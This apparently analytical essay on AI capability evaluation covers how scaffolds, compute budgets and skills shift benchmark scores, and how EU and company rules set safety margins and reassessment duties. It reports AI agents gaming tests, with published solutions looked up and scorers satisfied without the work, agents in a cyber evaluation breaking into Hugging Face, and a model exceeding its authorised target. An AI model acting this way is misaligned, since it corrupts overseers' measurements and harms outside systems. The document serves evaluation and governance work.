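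Readers can easily mistake a change of scaffold for progress in the model. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the press widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but the two scores came from different scaffolds. On the Standard scaffold, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so Sol had to keep working out each game again. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest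 in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

Both comparisons changed two settings at once, so they don't show how much each contributed. ARC Prize also stresses that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most real work. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how much a better scaffold would help in the hospital scenario.

### Scaffolds on other tasks

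In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison on questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. He registered his predictions in advance and tested five models from three companies on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another split the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and a third had the model write a complete plan before it could use any tools.

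On the harder questions, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. A software fault had stopped many of the Opus runs on the two more elaborate scaffolds. When Starace excluded the affected runs, the Opus gap doubled to 28 points, so the largest gap in the study depends on whether those runs are counted.

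Some of each gap is probably due to chance, because the best of three results is nearly always above the worst even if the scaffolds are equally good. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode to save money, and the simple loop had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds. His results show that scaffolds can matter with current models, but they don't cleanly separate the effect of the scaffold from that of its tools.

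The best evidence for lighter rules comes from a February comparison by METR (2026), which found no evidence that Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, outperform METR's own general scaffolds. METR measured each model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. When METR resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's scaffold in 50.7 per cent of samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5 per cent.

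Companies had put a lot of work into their commercial scaffolds, but METR's tests showed no clear gain from them. METR wasn't very surprised, because people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes along. The tests had no user, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help when nobody was there to reply. The comparison covered only two models, and METR says its versions of the commercial scaffolds were still rough.

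These findings may conflict less than they seem to. The Standard scaffold on ARC-AGI-3 left out the model's own earlier reasoning, which the model needed, while the scaffolds METR compared all worked reasonably well. If this explanation is right, testers gain most by finding and removing such obstacles, and much less by refining a scaffold that already works. The explanation is incomplete, however, because Starace's scaffolds also worked reasonably well and still produced sizeable gaps for some models.

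Scaffolds can also change the cost of a result. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold matched a general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. This saving could matter more to the criminal group in the hospital scenario than a few points of accuracy, because the group could pay for a hundred attempts instead of one. Gundlach and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned the specialist scaffolds too closely to the benchmarks. Most of the study's comparisons also use a single general scaffold as the baseline.

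In a 2023 review for the research group Epoch, Davidson and colleagues estimated that some improvements made after training raised performance by as much as using 10 to 100 times more training compute would have. Scaffolds have become much more complex since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Larger budgets

It is easier to change only the budget than only the scaffold. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI varied the budget for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used one simple scaffold and up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, and gave each model ten attempts per task. In half of the attempts, they told the model after each answer whether it was right or, on the medical benchmark, how well it had scored.

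| Benchmark | Typical budget in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

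The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since it comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models. The software gains are small because evaluators already allow millions of tokens on those benchmarks, and most of the benefit of a larger budget comes before that point. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an increase of about 25 per cent on the same benchmarks when starting from 1 million tokens. Any claim that extra compute "adds little" therefore needs to include the starting budget.

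Larger budgets change results more on cyber tasks. In a joint study published in March 2026, UK AISI gave its agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt, while the security company Irregular limited its agents to 1,000 steps. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's longer network exercise, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could finish the exercise with a larger budget.

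Budgets also change estimates of how fast models are improving. UK AISI measured the length of the cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time. It was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The Decoder reports that this length doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. These estimates cover narrow cyber exercises, so they may not apply to other work.

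UK AISI's explanation for the differences between subjects is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can run a program or try an exploit to see whether it works, but it has no similar test for a medical answer. The experiment by McFadyen and colleagues partly supports this. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. On three of the other benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

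An attacker often gets this feedback automatically. In the hospital scenario, the agent can see whether a stolen password opens the server, so it can keep trying without anyone checking its work. Ordinary customers may benefit less from a larger budget, because someone who asks for medical advice, for example, usually can't tell which of several answers is good. McFadyen and colleagues counted a binary task as solved if any submission was correct, and scores fell on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or last submission.

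### Adding skills

Skills are the enhancement an agent can most easily pick up for itself, and two careful studies of them found very different effects. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found the larger effect, tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without skills that experts had chosen for each task. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the average rose from 29.5 to 48.4 per cent.

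The selection of tasks probably inflates this gain. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the final set leaned towards tasks where skills help or harm. Li and colleagues also had no control group given an equal amount of irrelevant text. But they did test having agents write their own skills first, which lowered the pass rate by 8 to 12 points on the three combinations they tried.

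In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 98 public software skills, wrote ten programming jobs to suit each one, and ran every job with and without the skill in four combinations of model and scaffold. Across 3,920 pairs of runs, the skills raised the average share of checks passed from 76.6 to 76.9 per cent. Four skills clearly helped, two clearly did harm, and the other 92 had no statistically significant effect. The best skill raised the share by 17.7 points by leading the agent to a software library it often overlooked. The worst lowered it by 17 points because the agent followed the skill's template instead of the instructions it was given.

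Han and colleagues also found that 40 of the 98 skills changed from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, when they ran the same model in a different scaffold. They take this as evidence that a skill's value depends on the configuration. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because most of the effects were close to zero and chance alone could reverse about half of those. The study also used smaller models and only ten jobs per skill, too few to detect a modest effect.

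The two results are compatible because a typical public skill adds little to software work that the agent can already mostly do, while a well-chosen one can add a great deal to specialised work that it can't. The well-chosen skill is the relevant one for a misuse test, because a capable attacker would look for it. Testers who let an agent install a few skills at random could easily miss it and find no effect. They also can't try every skill, since Li and colleagues counted about two million, including duplicates across sources.

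### Whether the gains fade, and whether there is a ceiling

Starace's results mostly contradicted the common expectation, which he shared, that better models would need less help. On the easier questions, once he excluded the runs with the software fault, the gap between scaffolds was only 3 points for Opus, much smaller than for the weaker Haiku. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of any model in the same analysis. GPT-5.5 varied little between scaffolds at either level, so the model's family seemed to matter more than its general ability.

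McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from larger budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On four of six benchmarks, newer models also used less compute for the tasks they could solve. A budget that was generous last year may therefore still be enough for last year's tasks but too small to show what a new model can do.

The gain from skills does not follow a simple trend with model strength. In the same scaffold, Opus 4.7 gained 11.1 points and the newer Opus 4.8 gained 8.4, but GPT-5.5, a strong model, gained 15.8, far more than some weaker models.

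None of these studies found a general ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues treated a score as having levelled off when a tenfold increase in budget would add less than one point at the current rate of improvement. By this measure, all six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget, but none had done so on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. All ten models tested on UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

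A score that has stopped rising can still be misleading. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview levelled off, the first apparently because it could go no further and the second after it had completed most of the steps. A different scaffold might also have made the scores rise again. Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 is so close to the maximum that the test could barely measure any further improvement. These curves are therefore not enough to determine the right safety margin.

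### Realistic access can inflate the score

Realistic tools can also make an agent's score too high, because the agent can use them to get round the task. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI call this evaluation cheating, meaning that the model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it.

CAISI searched its past test records and found that some agents had looked up published solutions to cyber challenges and newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. It had allowed internet access in the coding test so that agents could install the software they needed. Other agents satisfied the automatic scoring without doing the intended work. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the records on two public benchmarks, and in 4.8 per cent on an internal cyber benchmark. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

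These shares are low, but they are minimums because CAISI's search tool could miss cases. The records also came from models that are now more than a year old. On the cyber challenges, GPT-5 found answers online more often than its predecessor, o3. This suggests the problem could grow as agents get better at searching, although there were only four such cases in all.

An agent can look something up during a test without cheating. A real attacker could read a public description of a known software flaw, so an agent that does the same in the hospital test is showing a relevant ability. The ability to find a walkthrough of the test itself, however, would be no use in a real hospital. The final score looks the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to read the records to tell them apart.

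METR ran into a more serious version of this problem in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same scaffold, and the estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs:

- When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours.
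- When it left the cheating runs out, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model, tasks and runs were the same. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and relied on other benchmark results and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. METR also believes that a scaffold's prompts and a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the configuration can also affect this error.

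### It can also do harm outside the test

An agent that tries to cheat on a test may also act outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

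OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents, so the incident was a failure of containment. It shows that testers can't assume that agents have only the access written into the plan, and that they also have to check what the agents can actually reach and watch them during the run. The incident isn't evidence of what happens when testers deliberately provide internet access.

OpenAI later drew on the incident to build a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra did so in none. These are OpenAI's own figures from a single test, and Astra's result doesn't rule out the behaviour elsewhere. Sol's result is especially worrying for evaluators because they need versions with few safeguards to measure what a determined attacker could achieve,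 and those versions can be the most dangerous to connect to real systems.

### What this means for a duty to match real access

The evidence supports the Code's requirement that evaluations match the expected use context, mainly because a configuration's effect is hard to predict. The effect may be zero, as in METR's comparison, or large enough to turn a poor result into a near-perfect one, so a developer cannot test the bare model and add a fixed number of points. A developer that sold Astra with retained reasoning but tested it without would have understated its ARC-AGI-3 score by at least 36 points.

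Instead of rebuilding every product their customers might use, testers could first run a small set of tasks in their own scaffold and in the most important products. A small trial would miss a difference of a few points but would probably catch one as large as Astra's. If the results are similar, a competent general scaffold may be good enough for the full test.

Matching the tools but not the budget would leave a serious gap, particularly in cyber tests. UK AISI recommends that evaluators report how the score changes as the budget grows. A large developer can afford this. In the March study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost the institute about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,550. More expensive models and longer exercises would cost more, which small outside evaluators may struggle to afford.

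The duty makes most sense if it concerns what the tools let the model do, not whether they connect to the real world. For the hospital scenario, testers can provide a working command line and a realistic network inside a closed environment, with saved web pages in place of the live internet. If they decide live internet access is essential, they need limits on what the agent can reach and someone who can stop the run.

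Evaluators also need to publish how they dealt with cheating, and ideally give the score under more than one rule, as METR did. Sol's time horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on the rule, and a reader could not have known which from the model's name and a full list of its tools.

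## How far ahead an evaluator must look, and for whose additions

Testers can use only the scaffolds and tools that exist at the time. A developer may release a model in March with a sound test result, and in October someone may publish a scaffold that makes it much better at breaking into networks. Whether the developer should have allowed for this in March depends on which text it follows. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable risks, but SB 53 has no rule about future tools. NIST's misuse draft recommends a buffer and lets the developer decide its size. The Code has the most developed duties to look ahead, but it does not specify the most important figure.

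### What counts as foreseeable

Recital (b) of the Code limits the Safety and Security chapter to models, not the AI systems that people build from them. Under the recital, an assessment should still include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the architecture of the surrounding system, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing resources available when the model runs, because these change the model's effects, for example by making safeguards work better or worse.

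Recital (b) covers scaffolds, tools and test-time compute, including those not yet built. But it creates no duty of its own, because signatories only "recognise" principles in the recitals and say what they "will" do in the Measures. To show that a developer had broken the Code, an official would have to cite a Measure and use the recital to argue what that Measure means. Measure 2.2, for example, requires "appropriate" risk scenarios. If the official read it together with recital (b), the developer would find it hard to defend as appropriate a set of scenarios in which nobody ever connects the model to a command line.

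The glossary doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable", though the term is easy to apply in some cases. A developer whose competitors already sell browsers and longer reasoning budgets can foresee both for its own model, but it can't foresee a scaffold that depends on an unpublished research idea. The term is harder to apply to public skill libraries. Nobody can predict which skill will appear next month, but a developer can be fairly sure that someone will publish a good one for testing network security. Whether the developer must account for that skill depends on whether it has to foresee kinds of product or only particular products.

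The second reading fits the Code better. Under another recital, on the precautionary principle, signatories should extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends when they identify risks, and Measure 3.1 lists forecasting general trends as one way to gather information. Trends concern kinds of things, so a developer can extrapolate from a year of steadily improving scaffolds without knowing who will write the next one.

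### The duties to look ahead

Six Measures require signatories to think about the future, and only two of them specify a period.

| Measure | What the signatory must consider | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | When it expects to have a model above the highest risk tier that any of its models has reached | The signatory estimates the date |
| 1.3 | How it expects people to develop, release and use its models, when it reviews its safety framework | 12 months |
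| 4.1 | A safety margin for changes and uncertainties, including later capability gains | None |
| 4.2 | Whether a risk that is acceptable now will "soon" stop being acceptable | "Soon" |
| 7.2 | The foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold | None |
| 7.3 | The techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further | Six months |

The 12-month period includes use by other people, because the glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or anyone else. But it is part of a check on whether the signatory's general procedures are adequate, and doesn't determine whether a particular model is safe enough to release. The six-month period applies to a single model but covers only the signatory's own plans. Neither period therefore establishes how far ahead a signatory must look for scaffolds that outsiders write.

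Measure 4.1 is the main provision on how far ahead an evaluator must look, and for whose additions. Signatories divide each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and apply a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues require the margin to account for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. Their examples are capability improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation, and people getting round the safeguards.

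They also mention the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which is useful because a developer can calibrate against it. If a company predicted last year that new scaffolds would add 5 points to a score and the scaffolds added 15, it has a reason to widen this year's margin.

Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to act before going ahead if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, even if the risk is acceptable on release day. The signatory could add safeguards, restrict the licence, delay the release or withdraw the model, and it must then assess the risk again. Recital (b) uses the language of foreseeability but does not itself require action.

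Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must explain its margins to the AI Office and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions that would undo its justification. In the hospital scenario, a good condition might be that a public scaffold raises the model's success rate on the developer's own tasks above 45 per cent, which anyone with the tasks could check. A developer could instead write "material advances in agent technology", but it would be much harder to hold the developer to that. Measure 7.2 would be a better rule if it required these conditions to be measurable, as Measure 4.1 does for risk tiers.

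### A margin without a number

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not specify its size. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing that risk.

Much depends on the missing number. Suppose a developer considers the risk unacceptable once the model succeeds in 50 per cent of simulated hospital break-ins. Its testers measure a success rate of 35 per cent and expect better scaffolds to add between 10 and 20 percentage points over the next year. Their forecast therefore runs from 45 to 55 per cent, with the limit at its midpoint.

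The developer adds its margin to the measured score and releases the model if the total is below 50. A margin of 10 points gives a total of 45, so the model is released. A margin of 20 points gives 55, so the developer has to add safeguards or wait. With the same model, test and forecast, the decision changes when the margin reaches 15 points. A developer that chose 10 points would be relying on the most favourable end of its own forecast, and the AI Office could fairly ask why. But a developer that had forecast a gain of 5 to 10 points would have passed without facing that question, so the forecast needs as much scrutiny as the margin.

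How far ahead a developer looks matters as much as how many points it expects the model to gain. If the gains arrive evenly through the year, the score reaches 50 per cent after nine months on the fastest forecast and after eighteen on the slowest. A developer that looks six months ahead expects a score of 40 to 45 per cent and can release with a 10-point margin. One that looks two years ahead expects 55 to 75 per cent and can't release without stronger safeguards. It is unclear whether nine months counts as "soon" under Measure 4.2.

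How far ahead an evaluator should look probably depends on whether the developer can still control access after release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can retest it after six months and restrict access if the score is close to the limit. A company that publishes the weights can't withdraw them, so it should allow for scaffolds that people will write for as long as anyone uses the model. Samwald and colleagues list release strategy among the possible sources of risk, which supports a wider margin for published weights, though they don't draw that conclusion themselves.

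Measurement error widens the forecast further. If the 35 per cent came from 100 independent runs, its 95 per cent interval is about 9 points either way. The scaffold forecast is uncertain by 5 points either side of its midpoint. If the two errors are independent and the developer is about equally confident in both ranges, the combined uncertainty is √(9² + 5²), or about 10 points, which gives a forecast of roughly 40 to 60 per cent. With 400 runs, the sampling error falls to about 5 points and the forecast narrows to 43 to 57 per cent. More runs can't narrow it much further, because the rest of the uncertainty is about what other people will build.

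Under-elicitation is different because it can only make the measured score too low. If weak prompting hid 5 points of ability, the true score today is 40 per cent, not 35, and the middle of the forecast moves from 50 to 55. A developer that treats this as ordinary noise around its measured score will set the margin too low.

There are decent reasons not to set a fixed margin. A ten-point gain may be a small improvement on a test of network attacks but a very serious one on a test of weapons knowledge. Measure 3.4 also lets signatories express a risk as a category such as "moderate", and a margin of 15 points can't be applied to a category. A fixed margin would also give developers a reason to choose tests on which scores rise slowly. The AI Office could still set a rule about method, using the existing duty in Measure 7.2 to ask every signatory for its forecast, the period it covers, and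 which end of the range the margin protects against.

### Anthropic's numerical buffer

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, set a buffer of 6x between the models under test and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic later dropped this number. The buffer was measured roughly by the computing power used in training, with an allowance for more efficient methods. The policy also said that testers should use 1 per cent of compute for elicitation and that Anthropic should repeat its tests every three months.

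In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Its techniques could not produce confident predictions of that kind, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the added risk to be minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

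The second version of the policy removed both figures. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), testers instead had to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect results. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set a precise buffer.

The same revision changed Anthropic's testing schedule to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a term that usually covers better prompts and scaffolds as well as fine-tuning. The second trigger matters because a buffer measured only in training scale would miss gains from scaffolds and tools. Anthropic had found that the old three-month schedule pushed its teams to test often but less thoroughly. The last round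 under that schedule was three days late because the teams were still improving their elicitation.

The margin a developer needs grows with the time between tests. In the example above, where scaffolds add up to 20 points a year, a developer that retests every three months needs about 5 points to cover gains before the next test, and one that retests every six months needs about 10. But if the shorter schedule leads to hurried elicitation, the weaker tests may understate the model's capability enough to cancel out that 5-point difference.

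The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has no numerical buffer. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that analyzes the risks remaining after its safeguards and describes its plans for monitoring them. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so its information can be seven months old by the time the next report comes out. Anthropic wants the reports to stay applicable for several months, which amounts to an informal look-ahead period, but the policy does not require a fixed forecast for that time.

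When Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, the AI governance research organisation GovAI reviewed the changes. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, though the net effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies respond. This reasoning partly applies to the buffer, because a figure that nobody could measure gave false comfort. But the figure also allowed Anthropic to discover and admit that it had fallen short, which would be much harder with an informal estimate.

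Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, by GovAI's count. As signatories of the Code, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google must give the AI Office details of their margins for models with systemic risk, but they don't have to publish those details.

### Training compute decides who is a provider

People other than the developer also improve models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain when someone else who changes a model becomes responsible for the result. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

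A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the original developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as work on the same model. A developer that later fine-tunes its own model remains responsible for it and has to assess systemic risk throughout the model's life. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the compute test for new models doesn't apply in this case.

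A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

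If a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and a bank fine-tunes it on its own records with 3 × 10²³, the bank has used 1 per cent of the original amount. That is far below the threshold for becoming a provider, which for this model is 10²⁵. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* gives the consultation draft's threshold as a fixed figure of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, which the bank would have exceeded a hundredfold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that under the final test modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently qualify.

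A company that only adds tools uses no training compute, so it would have passed under either version, even if its scaffold runs the model for thousands of hours.

| What happens | Training compute added | Who is the provider of the model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gives its own assistant a browser | None | The developer |
| A bank writes a scaffold and connects the model to its payment systems | None | The developer; the bank may be the provider of the resulting system |
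| A bank fine-tunes the model with 1 per cent of the original compute | 1 per cent | The developer |
| A company retrains the model with 40 per cent of the original compute | 40 per cent | The company, for the modified model |
| The developer clearly excludes the EU market, and a company builds the model into a product it sells there anyway | None | The company |

Companies could easily overlook the exception in the last row. If a developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use of its model in the Union, including as part of other products, a company that builds the model into a product for sale there becomes the model's provider, even if it has added only a scaffold.

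Ordinarily, the bank has duties only for its system, under the parts of the AI Act that apply to systems of that kind. The Act's rules for models still apply after someone builds the model into a larger product, so the developer keeps its duties. These include evaluating systemic risk, even when the bank's scaffold has changed what the model can do.

The Commission justifies its compute test partly by foreseeability. It expects very large modifications to change a model's systemic risk so much that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" the change, so it moves the Article 55 duties to the modifier. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and of additions that involve no training. The guidelines don't say this explicitly, and it is doubtful for tools, because a specialist scaffold could add 20 points without coming near the compute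 threshold. Scaffolds alone have produced larger gaps on some tests. A large training run on Finnish legal documents, meanwhile, could cross the threshold while hardly affecting the hospital scenario.

The Commission acknowledges that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability. It chose compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and it may change its approach as the technology develops. A test based on measured effect would catch the specialist scaffold, but someone would have to evaluate the model before and after every substantial change, and many small companies have neither the skill nor the money for that.

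### Who should answer for a stranger's scaffold

The strongest reason for holding the original developer responsible is that nobody else is equipped to do the evaluation. The developer has the version without safeguards, staff who know how to elicit the model's abilities, and records of how earlier models behaved. A customer usually sees only the finished product. If ten thousand companies build on one model, one thorough evaluation by the developer is also far cheaper than ten thousand poor ones. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also act on the result by lowering rate limits, changing the terms of use or withdrawing access.

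There is also a legal reason for developers to include other people's scaffolds in their assessments. When a customer adds only tools, the developer alone has a duty to assess the model's systemic risk. If the developer could exclude those scaffolds, European rules would not require anyone to assess the risk they add.

However, the set of tools that could be added to a model is open-ended, and a developer can't test every combination. A library of 1,000 skills contains about 166 million sets of three, and public libraries are already far larger. The developer also never sees private scaffolds. If it had to answer for the payment systems that a bank connects, the bank would have less reason to be careful, and the developer might forbid useful integrations. Hindsight adds to the problem, because almost any attack looks foreseeable after it has happened.

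The Code doesn't require developers to foresee every combination, so the objection doesn't count against it. A developer can prepare for the hospital scenario without knowing which scaffold the criminal group will write. Capable attackers will give the model a command line, a network scanner, a record of failed steps and plenty of time, and the developer can provide all of these in a test. Competent general scaffolds have sometimes matched specialised ones, so this kind of test can cover many products at once. The safety margin is meant to cover what the test misses. The developer has a much stronger excuse for not anticipating rare additions that supply a capability of their own, such as a private database of undisclosed software flaws.

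The bank should answer for the access it grants. This is close to how the guidelines divide responsibility between the provider of a model and the provider of a system, and to NIST's advice for companies that adapt models. It works reasonably well when each side tells the other what it knows. Recital (e) of the Code encourages signatories to cooperate with licensees and downstream companies, including through agreements to share information. But this too is only a recital, so a developer that never asks its customers what they have built may break no specific rule. Measure 10.1 requires it to keep a description of integrations only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of them.

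A company that sells a specialist hacking scaffold knows that its product makes the model more dangerous, and may even advertise the improvement, but it never becomes the model's provider under the compute test. A modest remedy would be to require the company to report large measured gains to the original developer, which could then test the model and scaffold together properly. This would cost a small firm much less than a full evaluation. It would help little if the model's weights had been published, because the developer can't withdraw them.

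The same problem arises when an agent installs skills for itself, because someone chose to let it install software, even if that decision is less obvious. If the developer's own product allows this, the developer can foresee this kind of addition and should test with a good selection of skills. If the developer supplied the model without that function and a bank's scaffold added it, the bank made the choice, and it can also limit the agent to skills that its staff have checked.

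## When a change after release calls for a new assessment

A safety margin lets a developer delay further testing because it covers some untested improvement. A new tool or scaffold may eventually use up the margin, and the developer then needs to test again. Under the Code, a signatory must reassess its model once it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for release no longer holds. California, New York and Illinois require a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and they let the largest developers define that phrase.

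### What triggers an update under the Code

Every Model Report contains the signatory's justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable. In Measure 7.6, Samwald and colleagues require an update if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. They give five examples of such grounds:

- a condition that the signatory listed in advance as undoing its justification has come about
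- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, "access to additional tools" or more test-time compute
- people's use of the model, or the systems they build it into, have changed materially or will do so
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- new developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because test methods have greatly improved

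A new tool triggers an update only if it materially changes the model's capabilities or affordances, and the Code does not define "material". A command line would probably meet that condition, unless the signatory had already tested the model with one, but a calculator is unlikely to. A developer that tests thoroughly before release with tools it might add later may therefore have less to do when it adds them. On a stricter reading, a material change in affordances always calls for an update, even if earlier tests covered it. The two readings may require similar amounts of work, since a signatory doesn't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

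A signatory may also have to update its report on a model that has not changed. For example, if a university group publishes a scaffold that doubles success rates on cyber tasks, last year's low score may no longer be good evidence of what the model can do.

The deadline for the update depends on what triggers it. Normally the signatory should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must complete both the update and a full assessment before offering the changed model on the market. New tools can count as such a change even when the weights stay the same, because the Code's glossary treats versions with access to different tools as different versions of a model.

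The stricter deadline prevents a developer from getting a plain chat model through its assessment, adding a command line a week later, and leaving customers exposed to the risk until the new tests are finished. The developer chooses the date of a deliberate change, so it can reasonably wait for the results, but it can't choose when an outsider publishes a scaffold.

The signatory does not need the AI Office's approval, however. It must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of its own sign-off, so customers may already be using the new tool when officials read the report. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can take up to 15 more business days, provided it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding.

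### Lighter tests and monitoring

Measure 1.2 also requires signatories to run lighter tests between full assessments, at "trigger points" that they can define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, test-time compute or affordances. A developer might rerun a short set of automated cyber tasks every month and whenever it gives the model a new kind of tool. If the results are worrying, the developer must investigate further or begin a full assessment.

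The signatory chooses its own trigger points, but it must describe and justify them in the safety framework it gives the AI Office. A signatory that defined them only by training compute would have trouble justifying that choice for an agent whose tools change every month.

Measure 3.5 adds post-market monitoring, partly to find out whether a Model Report needs updating. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as bug bounties, public leaderboards, and searches of software repositories and forums for patterns of use. These methods are only examples, but a signatory that sells its own products must monitor the model as part of those products, so the developer of a coding assistant can't monitor only the model on its own.

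Outside researchers help with this monitoring. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Outside access is valuable for tools and skills because outsiders may try combinations the developer's staff did not think of.

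### The six-month update and its exceptions

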